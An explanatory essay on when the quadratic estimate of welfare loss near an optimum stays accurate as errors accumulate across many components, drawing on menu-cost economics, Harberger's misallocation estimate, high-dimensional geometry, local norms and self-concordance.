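# When Many Small Errors Break the Quadratic Estimate of Welfare Loss

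## Why small errors near an optimum are expected to cost little

In economics and optimisation theory, the quadratic estimate of welfare loss is a rule for estimating how much welfare is lost through small mistakes. Welfare is a number W(x) that measures how good an outcome x is. If x* is the best outcome, the welfare lost by ending up a short distance from it is roughly proportional to the square of that distance. A mistake half as large therefore causes about a quarter of the loss, and one a tenth as large causes about a hundredth. Economists have used the rule to explain why sensible people and firms tolerate minor errors, and it offers some reassurance to anyone who has to act on an objective they know is slightly wrong.

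Most important outcomes, however, have many components. A public budget has hundreds of lines, and a planner who gets every line slightly wrong may end up far from the best budget overall. The rule is an approximation that holds near the optimum, so whether it applies depends on how far many small errors can move the budget from that point. We can examine this with the calculus of a maximum, first with one component and then with many.

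### One component

Suppose an amount x of some good has benefit ln x and cost x, so that welfare is W(x) = ln x − x. The slope of W is 1/x − 1, which is zero at x = 1. The second derivative, −1/x², is negative everywhere, so W is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards throughout. The point where a concave function has zero slope is its highest point, so the maximum is at x* = 1.

Write δ for the displacement, the difference between the outcome actually reached and x*, and L(δ) = W(x*) − W(x* + δ) for the loss. In the example L(δ) = δ − ln(1 + δ). A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function near a point as a sum of powers of the distance from that point, with coefficients that come from the derivatives there. For this loss it is

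L(δ) = ½δ² − ⅓δ³ + ¼δ⁴ − …

The expansion of the welfare loss in the displacement δ has no constant term, because the loss is zero when there is no displacement. It has no linear term, because the slope of W is zero at its maximum. For small δ, the largest remaining term is ½δ², which is the quadratic estimate.

| Displacement δ | True loss | Quadratic estimate | Error relative to true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
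| 0.01 | 0.0000497 | 0.0000500 | 0.7% too high |
| 0.05 | 0.00121 | 0.00125 | 3.3% too high |
| 0.1 | 0.00469 | 0.00500 | 6.6% too high |
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.500 | 63% too high |
| −0.1 | 0.00536 | 0.00500 | 6.7% too low |
| −0.5 | 0.193 | 0.125 | 35% too low |
| −0.9 | 1.403 | 0.405 | 71% too low |

Halving the displacement from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the true loss by 3.9, close to the factor of 4 that the quadratic rule gives. Farther from the optimum, the estimate overstates the loss from having too much of the good. It understates the loss from having too little, because ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero while the parabola stays finite.

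### Many components

Now let x be a vector with d components. The gradient ∇W is the vector of slopes, one for each component, and the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, one for each pair of components. Davenport and Romberg (2026), in *Differentiable functions*, a set of lecture notes, give the definitions and the versions of Taylor's theorem for one and for many variables. Applied to the loss, the expansion becomes

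L(δ) = ½ δᵀHδ + cubic terms + quartic terms + …

where H is the Hessian of L at δ = 0. Since L carries W with its sign reversed, H is minus the Hessian of W at x*, and for concave W the quantity δᵀHδ is never negative. The cubic and quartic terms come from the third and fourth derivatives of L. With two components the quadratic estimate is ½(h₁₁δ₁² + 2h₁₂δ₁δ₂ + h₂₂δ₂²). The diagonal entries h₁₁ and h₂₂ give the curvature along each component, and h₁₂ records how an error in one component changes the cost of an error in the other. Suppose h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 2 and h₁₂ = 1. Two errors of 0.1 in the same direction then cost 0.03, while errors of 0.1 and −0.1 cost only 0.01.

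The linear term vanishes here too, because the argument reduces to the case of one component. Udell (2025), in *Optimality conditions and convexity*, proves this for minima, and maximising a concave function is the same as minimising its negative. Along any straight line through x*, welfare is a function of one variable with its maximum at x*, so its slope there is zero. That slope is the dot product of the gradient and the line's direction. Since it is zero for every direction, the gradient must be zero.

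The proof requires x* to lie in the interior of the set of possible outcomes, so that it can be moved in either direction. If a constraint keeps the planner from reaching a better point, welfare can have a nonzero slope at the constrained optimum. For example, if W(x) = −x and x cannot be negative, the best choice is x = 0. An error of δ then reduces welfare by exactly δ, so halving the error only halves the loss.

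A zero gradient also doesn't guarantee that the quadratic term is useful. Udell gives the example of x⁴, whose second derivative is zero at its minimum, x = 0. If the loss is δ⁴, the quadratic estimate is zero for every displacement δ, and the quartic term is the entire loss. The rule therefore requires positive curvature in every direction, which means that the matrix H must be positive definite (δᵀHδ > 0 for every nonzero δ).

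### From a wrong objective to a wrong outcome

So far the displacement has simply been given. In practice it often has a cause further back: somebody maximises a stated objective that differs a little from W. Suppose the stated objective is W plus an error whose gradient near x* is a vector g. The maximiser stops where the total slope is zero. At x* + δ the slope of W is about −Hδ, so the stopping condition is −Hδ + g = 0, and

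δ ≈ H⁻¹g.

Spokoiny (2025), in *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization*, proves that this formula is exact when the original function is quadratic and the error is linear. (He minimises, so his formula has the opposite sign.) He also reduces any smooth error to a linear one. For functions that are not quadratic, he shows that the formula's inaccuracy is at most a multiple of the square of the predicted shift, where the multiple depends on the third derivatives.

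The example with ln x − x shows the sort of gap to expect between predicted and actual values. A planner who understates the cost of the good by a tenth maximises ln x − 0.9x, so g = 0.1. With H = 1, the formula predicts a displacement of 0.1, which gives a quadratic estimate of the loss of 0.005. The planner actually chooses x = 1/0.9, a displacement of 0.111, and loses 0.00575.

Substituting δ = H⁻¹g into the quadratic estimate gives a loss of ½ gᵀH⁻¹g. When W is quadratic and the error is linear, the stated objective rises by exactly this amount as the outcome moves away from x*, so someone who watches only the stated objective will see an improvement as large as the true loss.

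Stronger curvature increases the loss from a displacement of given size, but it reduces the loss from an objective error of given size because the optimum moves less. If W is quadratic, an objective error g along a direction with curvature h moves the outcome by g/h and causes a loss of g²/(2h). With g = 0.1, reducing h from 1 to 0.01 increases the shift from 0.1 to 10 and the loss from 0.005 to 0.5. Small errors in the objective therefore guarantee a small displacement only where welfare is not too flat.

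*Tilt stability, uniform quadratic growth, and strong metric regularity of the subdifferential* (Drusvyatskiy and Lewis, 2012) studies when a small change to a function moves its minimiser only slightly. A minimum is tilt-stable if adding a small linear function leaves a single minimiser nearby, which moves by no more than a fixed multiple of the change. If the function, after every such small change, still grows at least as fast as κ times the squared distance from its new minimiser, adding a linear function with gradient g moves the minimiser by at most |g|/(2κ). For smooth functions, tilt stability is equivalent to a positive definite Hessian at the minimum, the same condition that the quadratic estimate needs. Without smoothness, quadratic growth around the original minimum does not guarantee tilt stability. The paper's counterexample is (|x| + |y|)², which is convex and grows at least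 quadratically around its minimum at the origin. Adding t(x + y) for any non-zero t replaces the single minimiser with a line segment of equally good ones.

### Near-rational behaviour and menu costs

Economists used the missing linear term in a 1980s argument about recessions. Keynesian models rely on prices or wages that adjust slowly, and critics objected that rational firms would make any profitable adjustment. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen replied in 1985 that slow adjustment could be what they called near-rational. Someone who keeps an old price or wage after a shock gives up only a second-order gain, which shrinks with the square of the shock, but the effect on output and employment can still be first-order, or proportional to the shock itself. A later paper, *Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations*, places their model between the full optimisation of classical theory and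 the outright irrationality that critics saw in the Keynesian one.

Mankiw (1985), in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, made the argument with a monopoly firm. The firm sets its price one period ahead, based on a forecast of total demand in money terms. If demand turns out one per cent lower than forecast, the price is about one per cent too high relative to everything else. To correct it, the firm must pay a menu cost, the expense of printing new catalogues and informing the sales staff. The firm corrects the price if the profit it would recover exceeds the menu cost.

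That profit is second-order because the firm started at its profit-maximising price. Mankiw measures welfare by total surplus, the sum of profit and the benefit to consumers, which is highest when price equals cost. At the monopoly price, total surplus is already falling as price rises, so a further increase causes a first-order loss. Mankiw computed the ratio of the social gain from correcting the price to the private gain, for a one per cent contraction in demand. He chose that figure as typical, citing estimates that the standard deviation of postwar monetary shocks in the United States was 1.4 per cent in annual data and 0.5 per cent in quarterly data. The ratio is 23 when the price elasticity of demand is ten (a one per cent rise in price cuts sales by about ten per cent) and over 200 when the elasticity is two.

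A short calculation comes close to both numbers. If e is the elasticity and s is the relative error in the price, then to leading order the firm loses ½(e − 1)s² of its revenue and society loses s times that revenue, so the ratio of society's loss to the firm's is 2/((e − 1)s). At s = 0.01, this ratio is 22 for an elasticity of ten and 200 for an elasticity of two. Most of the gap between 22 and Mankiw's 23 comes from the cubic term in the firm's profit. A firm with revenue of $1 million and an elasticity of ten loses about $450 by leaving the price alone, so a menu cost of $500 is enough to keep the wrong price in place, even though society loses about $10,000.

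The damage also depends on the direction of the shock, because the effect is first-order. In Mankiw's model, an unexpected contraction always lowers welfare, possibly by far more than the menu cost. An expansion lowers it by no more than the menu cost and may raise it, since it pushes the monopolist's price towards marginal cost. Blanchard and Kiyotaki (1985) extended the result to an economy of many monopolistically competitive firms, where an aggregate demand externality lets small menu costs have large effects on output and welfare.

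Economists have disagreed about how small a menu cost can be. In *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, which shares its main title with Mankiw's paper, Nath and Stretcher (2005) extended his model to several periods and found that firms may need "relatively large" menu costs to hold their prices if they believe the shock is permanent. This is to be expected if small second-order losses recur and add up every period while the firm pays to change its price only once.

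For welfare, the main lesson of this literature is that the loss from a small error is second-order only if welfare itself is at its maximum at the starting point. Mankiw's firm starts at the price that maximizes its own profit, not total surplus, so a small pricing error can have a first-order effect on surplus. In what follows, x* is the maximum of W itself, so the linear term is zero. But the economists' calculation covers one price that is one per cent off, and we cannot infer from an error in one component what happens when thousands of components are off together.

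### The challenge from many components

The belief that small errors near an optimum are harmless, here called the quadratic comfort, combines the claim that the loss is small with the claim that the quadratic estimate gives its size accurately. Either claim can be true without the other. If the loss is δ⁴, where δ is the displacement from the optimum, a displacement of 0.1 causes a loss of only 0.0001, but the quadratic estimate is zero. The estimate is exact at every distance if the loss is ½δ², yet a displacement of 10 then produces a loss of 50.

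Accuracy needs a standard. Fix a tolerated relative error η, and let the region of validity be the set of displacements for which the quadratic estimate is within η of the true loss. For ln x − x and η of 10 per cent, the region reaches about 0.15 to either side of the optimum. The challenge to the quadratic comfort is then an argument in four steps:

1. Each of the d components of the outcome is off by about ε.
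2. These errors combine into a displacement of length about ε√d.
3. The region of validity has a radius r that does not grow with d.
4. Therefore, once d is larger than (r/ε)², the displacement lies outside the region of validity and the quadratic estimate fails.

If the radius stayed at 0.15 while the number of components grew, errors of 0.01 in each component would leave the region once there were more than 225 components. With 10,000 components, the displacement would have length 1, more than six times the radius. This conclusion concerns only the estimate's accuracy. The true loss could be larger or smaller than the estimate, as in the one-component example, where it was smaller for a large upward displacement and larger for a large downward one.

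## How many small errors make one large displacement

The second step of the challenge is that errors of about ε in each of d components combine into a displacement of length about ε√d. This is geometrically correct, but its relevance to welfare is less clear because the length also depends on how the planner chooses to list the components.

### From Pythagoras to ε√d

Errors in two components, δ₁ and δ₂, form the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and the outcome lies at a distance √(δ₁² + δ₂²) from x*. An error in a third component is at right angles to that line, so a second use of Pythagoras gives √(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²). Every further component adds its own square. If each error has size ε, the d squares sum to dε², and

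‖δ‖ = √(dε²) = ε√d.

Squaring removes the signs of the errors, so the length of the displacement is the same whether the errors all have the same sign or mixed signs. The welfare loss may differ greatly between the two cases.

Errors are seldom all the same size. In *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra*, Boyd and Vandenberghe divide the length of a vector by √d to get its root-mean-square value, which they treat as the typical size of an entry. If ε is the root-mean-square error, the length of any displacement is exactly ε√d. But this value can differ greatly from most of the individual errors. If one component is off by 5 and the other 9,999 are perfect, the root-mean-square error is 0.05 and the length is 5, the same as for 10,000 errors of 0.05.

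For ε = 0.05, the length and two other measures of total error are as follows.

| Components d | Largest error ε | Euclidean length ε√d | Sum of absolute errors εd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 50,000 |

### The corners of a cube

The outcomes within ε of x* in each of the d components fill a cube centred on x*. The middle of each face is at distance ε from x*, whatever d is. A corner differs from x* by ε in every component, so its distance is ε√d.

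The lecture notes *Surprises in high dimensions* compare a cube of side 1 with a sphere of radius 1 around the same centre. In d dimensions, the cube's faces are ½ from the centre and its corners are √d/2 from it. In two dimensions the square fits inside the circle. In four the corners touch the sphere, and in more than four they stick out. In the same way, the corners of the planner's cube move outside a region of validity of fixed radius as d grows, even if the middles of the faces are well inside it.

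In high dimensions, most points in a cube are far from its centre, not just the corners. The notes pick a point at random from a d-dimensional cube that extends 1 to either side of its centre. Each squared coordinate averages ⅓, so the squared length averages d/3, and the chance of landing within distance 1 of the centre is at most e^(−d/10). For d = 100, that is about 1 in 22,000. If errors are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 in 10,000 components, the outcome will typically be about 2.9 from x*, compared with 5 at a corner.

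In a stranger example, *High Dimensional Space Oddity* (2024) places a ball of radius 1 at every corner of an n-dimensional cube that extends 1 to either side of the origin, and encloses them all in a cube that extends 2 to either side. The corners are √n from the origin, so a ball at the origin that just touches the others has radius √n − 1. For n > 9 this radius is more than 2, so the inner ball pokes out through the faces of the enclosing cube.

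### What each measure of total error is for

The three measures in the table are all ℓp norms. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses the general rule that, for a given error per component, the ℓp norm grows as d^(1/p). Setting p to infinity, 2 and 1 gives ε, ε√d and εd. *Convex Optimization* (Boyd and Vandenberghe) lists an approximation method for each norm, and the one that minimises the largest error is called Chebyshev or minimax approximation.

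An inspector can use the largest error to check whether every component is within its tolerance, but it does not measure how many components are off. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that changing one corner pixel of an image by ε scores the same on this measure as changing every pixel by ε, though the two changes do not look equally large.

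The Euclidean length of δ is the straight-line distance from x*. When all components have the same curvature and do not interact, the quadratic estimate depends on δ only through this length.

The sum of absolute errors measures how much would have to move to correct every error. *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (Harberger 2009, a reprint of a 1954 paper) computes both a total of this kind and a welfare loss from the same data. Harberger took the profit rates of 73 American manufacturing industries in 1924–28 and read a high rate as a sign that an industry had too few resources, and a low rate as a sign that it had too many. He estimated that correcting these misallocations would shift about 4 per cent of the resources in manufacturing, or 1½ per cent of those in the whole economy. For the welfare loss he squared the errors. If rᵢ is the proportion by which price differs from cost in industry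 i, qᵢ is its sales and demand has an elasticity of one, the loss is ½Σrᵢ²qᵢ. This is a quadratic estimate with sales as the curvature and no interactions. The loss came to $59 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of national income.

A sum over components also limits how far many small errors can shift a quantity that depends on them linearly. The best-known use of this fact is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which studies images altered almost invisibly so that a classifier gets them wrong. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n pixels and the weights have average size m, raising the pixels with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε increases the total by εmn. With enough pixels, that increase can be large even when ε is small.

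The classifier's total has a nonzero slope at the starting image, whereas welfare has zero slope at x*. The εd growth in the classifier argument therefore does not carry over to the welfare loss, whose lowest-order terms are quadratic in the errors.

### Counting one thing many times

Harberger considered whether his 73 industries were too coarse. In a footnote, he imagined an industry made up of three equal sub-industries with excess profits of 10, 20 and 30 per cent of sales. Using the average of 20 per cent gives a loss of 2 per cent of sales, while calculating the loss for each sub-industry separately gives 2⅓ per cent. If all three had excess profits of 20 per cent, splitting the industry would not change the loss, but the list of errors would still grow from one entry to three, and its Euclidean length from 0.2 to 0.35.

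He judged the bias from such averaging to be small. More recently, Baqaee and Farhi used finer data, on mark-ups of price over cost at individual American firms, to estimate that removing misallocation would raise total factor productivity (output from given inputs) by about 15 per cent. That is two orders of magnitude above Harberger's figure. They urge caution about the exact number because the data are imperfect and needed a lot of imputation. Their period and methods also differ from his, so the finer breakdown need not account for the whole gap.

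The case of identical sub-industries can be pushed to an extreme. Suppose that welfare depends only on the average of k copies of one quantity, with curvature h in that average, and that every copy moves by ε. The displacement has length ε√k. But the average has moved by only ε, so the quadratic estimate is ½hε² for every k. With h = 1, ε = 0.05 and a million copies, the length is 50 and the loss is 0.00125. Each entry of the Hessian is h/k², which makes the curvature along the direction of the shift h/k, and this falls exactly as fast as the squared length rises. (Moves that leave the average alone cost nothing, so H here is not positive definite and x* is one of many equally good points.)

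Digital images come close to this, since neighbouring pixels contain much the same information. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s and measured how long a perturbation had to be for the classifier to misread 99 per cent of the digits. The length was 4.6 for images of 28 × 28 pixels. When they enlarged the images to 200 × 200 by interpolation, with some random noise in both sets, the length rose to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image (the square root of the number of pixels). The root-mean-square change stayed at about 0.16 per pixel, and the perturbations looked no bigger.

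Neural networks behave differently. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) rescaled photographs of dogs and churches to several sizes between 64 × 64 and 320 × 320 pixels. The intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary, hardly changed, yet the networks became easier to fool as the resolution rose. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports the same trend, but in its figures the perturbation needed to fool the classifier shrinks by one measure and grows by another. On one set of images, the mean squared change that sufficed fell from 0.000667 at a resolution of 64 to 0.0000432 at 400, so the typical change per pixel fell to about a quarter of its earlier size. But there were 39 times as many pixels, so the Euclidean length of the perturbation rose by about 60 per cent.

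Euclidean length can also understate the welfare loss from an error. If welfare depends on the total of k budget lines and not on their average, an error of ε in each line moves the total by kε and reduces welfare by ½hk²ε². As k increases, this loss grows faster than the squared length, kε².

At the other extreme, some long displacements cause no welfare loss. A tax on one good steers buyers away from it, which causes a deadweight loss, a loss of welfare beyond the money the government collects. If the government taxes every good at the same rate and returns the money as a lump sum, relative prices stay the same and there is no deadweight loss. *How More Taxes Can Be Better Than Less* (1998) connects the two cases in a simple model. As the government taxes more goods, the vector of tax rates keeps getting longer, but the total loss rises to a maximum and then falls to zero.

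### The local norm

The local norm, √(δᵀHδ), measures displacement while taking the curvature of welfare into account, as these examples require. Half its square is the quadratic estimate, so a local norm of 0.1 means an estimated loss of 0.005, however many components δ has. The local norm is ε√(hd) for d separate components with equal curvature h, ε√h for k copies that matter through their average, and kε√h for k lines that matter through their total.

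Hanzely, Pasechnyuk and colleagues (2022), in *A Damped Newton Method Achieves Global O(1/k^2) and Local Quadratic Convergence Rate*, show in one line that the local norm survives any invertible linear change of variables. Let x = Ay, where y holds the new variables and A is a matrix. A displacement z in the new variables corresponds to δ = Az in the old ones, and the chain rule turns the Hessian into AᵀHA. Then

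zᵀ(AᵀHA)z = (Az)ᵀH(Az) = δᵀHδ.

The Euclidean length of z, by contrast, is ‖A⁻¹δ‖, which can be much larger or smaller than ‖δ‖. If a planner records a budget line in cents instead of dollars, an error of 0.05 becomes 5, but the curvature drops from 1 to 1/10,000, so the local norm stays 0.05. The three equal expressions above do not require A to be invertible, so they also cover copying, where A averages k new variables into one old variable.

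The local norm came into optimisation for a similar reason. Newton's method repeatedly jumps to the best point of the local quadratic approximation to find an optimum. Its steps do not depend on the choice of linear coordinates, but the standard convergence proofs used norms that do. *Quasi-Newton Methods* (2016) recounts that Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovski fixed this mismatch by replacing the Euclidean norm with the local norm. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) defines a Dikin ellipsoid as the set of points within a given local-norm distance of a centre. In ordinary coordinates, the ellipsoid is long in directions where the function is flat and short where it curves strongly. The radius r in the challenge has a meaning independent of the planner's choice of coordinates only if it is also a distance in the local norm.

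Economists who study taxation have their own version of δᵀHδ, which Goulder and Williams say is usually called the "Harberger double sum". To find the excess burden (another name for deadweight loss) when several tax rates change together, they add up the burden of each change across all markets, then add the totals for all the changes.

The local norm corrects for double counting, but it still grows with √d. For a budget of 10,000 lines with h = 1 and ε = 0.05, the local norm is 5 if every line matters separately, but 0.5 if the lines are really 100 programmes, each copied 100 times and mattering only through its average.

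### A large loss and an accurate estimate

With equal curvature h, an error of ε in each component and no interactions, the quadratic estimate of the loss is ½hε²d, which is proportional to the number of components, d. For h = 1 and ε = 0.05, the estimate is 0.125 with 100 components, 12.5 with 10,000 and 1,250 with a million. If welfare is exactly quadratic, these figures are exact, so having many components can make the loss large without making the quadratic estimate inaccurate.

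Whether a loss of 1,250 is serious depends on total welfare at the optimum. If each component contributes 1 to that total, a million components contribute a million, and the loss is 0.125 per cent. The percentage is the same with 100 components. Likewise, if one firm in Mankiw's model loses $450 out of revenue of $1 million, 10,000 such firms lose $4.5 million out of $10 billion.

Tanay and Griffin made the corresponding objection to Goodfellow and colleagues. They argued that the perturbation shifts the classifier's total in proportion to the number of pixels, but the total grows in the same proportion, so the ratio stays constant. Their calculation assumes that the weights keep the same typical size as pixels are added. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that engineers usually start a network with weights that shrink as 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, to keep its internal totals at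 a steady size. The shift from a perturbation aligned with the weights then grows as √d, while the total stays about the same size.

Dividing by a large total can also make almost any loss look trivial. In *Anything is Small*, Bryan Caplan recalls hearing that the economist Paul Samuelson made this complaint about Harberger's estimate, though Caplan is not sure of the attribution. Harberger remarked that 0.1 per cent of national income was still over $300 million a year when he wrote.

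Total welfare need not grow with d, just as a machine with more parts is not always worth more. Suppose that welfare at the optimum is 100 for any number of components, and that no outcome has welfare below zero. The loss then cannot exceed 100. At 0.00125 per component, the quadratic estimate exceeds 100 when there are more than 80,000 components, so it must be wrong above that number.

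## Where the second-order approximation holds

The third step of the challenge says that the quadratic estimate is accurate only within some radius r of the optimum, and that r does not grow with the number of components. An exact formula for the loss shows that the estimate becomes inaccurate because the curvature changes, which may or may not happen as distance from the optimum increases.

### The loss as an average of curvature

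Let the outcome move in a straight line from x* to x* + δ, and let t be the fraction of the way it has gone. The loss so far is L(tδ), a function of t alone. Its second derivative is δᵀ∇²L(tδ)δ, where ∇²L(tδ) is the Hessian of the loss at that point on the path. Both the loss and its slope are zero at t = 0, so integrating the second derivative twice gives the whole loss:

L(δ) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀ∇²L(tδ)δ dt.

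The weight 1 − t appears because curvature at any point steepens the slope for the rest of the path. Curvature near the start therefore adds more to the loss than the same curvature near the end.

If the Hessian is the same all along the path, δᵀHδ comes out of the integral, and what remains, ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt, equals ½. The loss is then exactly ½δᵀHδ, however long δ is. In every other case the loss is half a weighted average of the curvature along the path, while the quadratic estimate is half the curvature at the start. An average cannot lie outside the range of the values that go into it. So if curvature along the path stays between 1 − η and 1 + η times its starting value, then

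(1 − η) · ½δᵀHδ ≤ L(δ) ≤ (1 + η) · ½δᵀHδ.

Here η is a fraction of the estimate, not of the true loss. The two fractions differ little when η is small. For example, a gap of 10 per cent of the estimate is at most 11 per cent of the true loss. The bounds below use the estimate as the base because this simplifies the algebra.

In the example with W = ln x − x, the curvature of the loss at x is 1/x². It falls by 17 per cent between x = 1 and x = 1.1, from 1 to 0.826, but the true loss is only 6 per cent below the estimate because it depends on a weighted average of the curvature along the path, which is 0.938. This is close to 0.937, the curvature a third of the way along. The two are equal when curvature changes at a steady rate.

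A loss with a ripple in it shows how little distance matters by itself. Take one component and let

L(δ) = ½δ² + 0.00005(100δ − sin 100δ).

The loss has curvature 1 + ½ sin 100δ at distance δ. This stays between ½ and 1½, so welfare is concave. The quadratic estimate is ½δ². At δ = 0.031, the true loss is 32 per cent above the estimate because the path has crossed only a stretch of high curvature. At δ = 1, the path has crossed about sixteen full swings in curvature, the highs and lows have nearly cancelled, and the true loss is only 1 per cent above the estimate. With a tolerance η of 10 per cent, the estimate is valid up to a distance of 0.006, invalid from there to about 0.11, and valid again at every greater distance, so the region of validity need not be a ball.

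### A limit on how fast the Hessian changes

A planner will seldom know the curvature at every point on the path, but may know how fast it can change. Suppose that the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance: between two points a distance s apart, the curvature in any direction of unit length differs by at most Ms. Mathematicians call such a Hessian Lipschitz continuous. At a fraction t of the way along the path, the outcome is t‖δ‖ from x*, so δᵀ∇²L(tδ)δ differs from δᵀHδ by at most Mt‖δ‖³. Put this into the integral, where ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = 1/6, and the result is

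|L(δ) − ½δᵀHδ| ≤ (M/6)‖δ‖³.

*Matching the Lower Bounds* (2026) takes this inequality from a 2018 textbook by Nesterov, and *Unified Convergence Theory of Stochastic and Variance-Reduced Cubic Newton Methods* (2023) also credits a 2006 paper by Nesterov and Polyak. Both papers study cubic Newton methods, which use the inequality. A step of Newton's method may end far outside the range where the quadratic approximation is accurate. Cubic Newton methods add a penalty proportional to ‖δ‖³ to the approximation before minimizing it, to account for the error that long steps could introduce.

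To turn the inequality into a relative error, suppose that the curvature at x* is at least m in every direction. The quadratic estimate is then at least ½m‖δ‖², and dividing the one by the other gives

relative error ≤ M‖δ‖/(3m).

With ‖δ‖ = ε√d, the error is sure to be within η if

ε ≤ 3mη/(M√d).

Suppose m = 1, M = 0.1 and η = 0.1. The estimate is then guaranteed to be accurate within a ball of radius 3. With 10,000 components, √d is 100, so each component can be off by 0.03. At that limit, the quadratic estimate is at least 4.5, and the cubic bound on its error is 0.45. With a hundred times as many components, the tolerance would fall to 0.003.

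For some functions, the bound cannot be improved. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich 2024) gives the example ½‖δ‖² + ‖δ‖³/6, for which M and m are both 1. The gap between this loss and its quadratic estimate is exactly ‖δ‖³/6, the largest that the inequality allows, and the relative error is ‖δ‖/3 in any number of dimensions. If welfare has this shape, the third step of the challenge is correct. That step can even be too generous to the quadratic estimate, because M may rise with d. In another of the paper's examples, where the cubic term depends on the sum of all the components, M is d^(3/2) and the ball shrinks as components are added.

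The ball bound is a sufficient condition for accuracy but not a necessary one, so the estimate can also be accurate outside the ball. In the example with the ripple, M is 50, so for η of 10 per cent the guaranteed radius is 0.006. The estimate first goes wrong almost exactly there, but it is accurate again everywhere beyond 0.11. The fourth step of the challenge, that a displacement longer than r makes the estimate fail, therefore does not follow from the ball bound. To show that the estimate fails, one must show that the weighted average of the curvature, along the path that the outcome actually took, is more than η away from its starting value. When welfare is a sum of separate parts, that average can be within η of its starting value even at distances far beyond the guaranteed radius.

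### When M and m are the wrong measures

The ball bound combines the fastest change of curvature anywhere with the weakest curvature in any direction, even if these belong to different components. If the lines of the budget with m = 1 and M = 0.1 do not interact, recording one line in cents instead of dollars lowers that line's curvature from 1 to 0.0001. This lowers m to 0.0001, while the other lines keep M at 0.1. The guaranteed radius falls from 3 to 0.0003, although the budget itself is unchanged. Farina (2025), in *Self-concordant functions*, makes the same criticism of the standard analysis of Newton's method, in which the radius of guaranteed fast convergence changes with the choice of coordinates.

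One solution is to measure everything in the local norm, √(δᵀHδ). Katsevich divides the change in the Hessian between x* and a nearby point by the distance between them, with both measured in units set by H. If this ratio is at most c throughout a neighbourhood and the displacement has local norm r, the derivation above gives a relative error of at most cr/3. This bound doesn't depend on m, because a displacement in a flat direction now counts as short. The ratio also compares each point only with x*, so rapid changes in curvature between two other points don't weaken the bound unless they add up to a large change relative to x*.

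A second difficulty is that M may not exist. Farina's example is x − ln x, which is the loss in the running example plus a constant. Its curvature, 1/x², changes at a rate of 2/x³, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The planner can instead bound the rate on an interval that stays away from zero. For x between 0.893 and 1.107, the rate is at most 2.81, and the ball bound guarantees an error of at most 10 per cent of the estimate up to a distance of 0.107. The estimate actually stays that accurate to about 0.135 below the optimum and 0.169 above it. But the planner has to choose the interval before working out M, and a bad choice gives a poor guarantee.

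*Parameter-Free Cubic-Regularized Newton Method* (2026) relaxes the condition in another way. It bounds the Hessian's rate of change by a constant plus a multiple of the gradient's length, so the Hessian can change faster where the gradient is longer. When the multiple is zero, the paper's inequalities reduce to the standard ones. The relaxed condition covers exponential functions, whose third derivative is proportional to their slope, but not the logarithm, because near zero the third derivative of ln x grows as 1/x³ and its slope only as 1/x.

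### Self-concordance

A condition that does cover the logarithm compares the third derivative with the curvature at the same point. The loss is self-concordant if it is convex and, at every point and for every direction h,

|D³L[h, h, h]| ≤ 2(D²L[h, h])^(3/2),

where D²L[h, h] and D³L[h, h, h] are the second and third derivatives of L along h. Doubling h multiplies both sides by eight, so the length of h is irrelevant, and so is the choice of coordinates. For one component the condition is |L‴| ≤ 2(L″)^(3/2). With L″ = 1/x² and L‴ = −2/x³, the two sides are equal, which makes the logarithm the most extreme function that the condition allows.

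*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) dates self-concordance to 1988, when Nesterov introduced it for interior-point methods. These algorithms stay inside the permitted region by adding a penalty, often logarithmic, that rises to infinity at the edge. Nesterov and Nemirovski later built a general theory of such methods based on self-concordance.

TTIC's *Self-Concordant Analysis of Newton's Method* (2026), a set of lecture notes, derives from this condition a lower and an upper limit on the loss. Let q(t) be the square root of δᵀ∇²L(tδ)δ, the length of the whole displacement when the curvature at point t sets the units. At the start q(0) = r, the local norm of δ. Self-concordance implies that q changes at a rate of at most q², which is the same as saying that 1/q changes at a rate of at most 1. So 1/q(t) lies between 1/r − t and 1/r + t, and

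r²/(1 + tr)² ≤ δᵀ∇²L(tδ)δ ≤ r²/(1 − tr)²,

where the upper limit needs r < 1. The middle term is the curvature in the exact formula for the loss. Multiply all three terms by 1 − t and integrate, and the result is

r − ln(1 + r) ≤ L(δ) ≤ −r − ln(1 − r).

| Local norm r | Smallest possible loss | Quadratic estimate | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00469 | 0.00500 | 0.00536 |
| 0.5 | 0.0945 | 0.125 | 0.193 |
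| 0.9 | 0.258 | 0.405 | 1.403 |

At r = 0.1, the true loss is between 6 per cent below the estimate and 7 per cent above it. At r = 0.5, it can be as much as 24 per cent below or 55 per cent above. When W = ln x − x, the loss from having too much of the good equals the lower limit, and the loss from having too little equals the upper limit.

To keep the approximation's error within 10 per cent, r can be at most 0.135. If 10,000 components each have curvature 1 and do not interact, this allows an error of 0.00135 in each, much less than the 0.03 that the ball bound gave. The limit is smaller mainly because self-concordance lets the Hessian change at a rate of up to 2 at a point with curvature 1, twenty times the M of 0.1 assumed in the earlier calculation.

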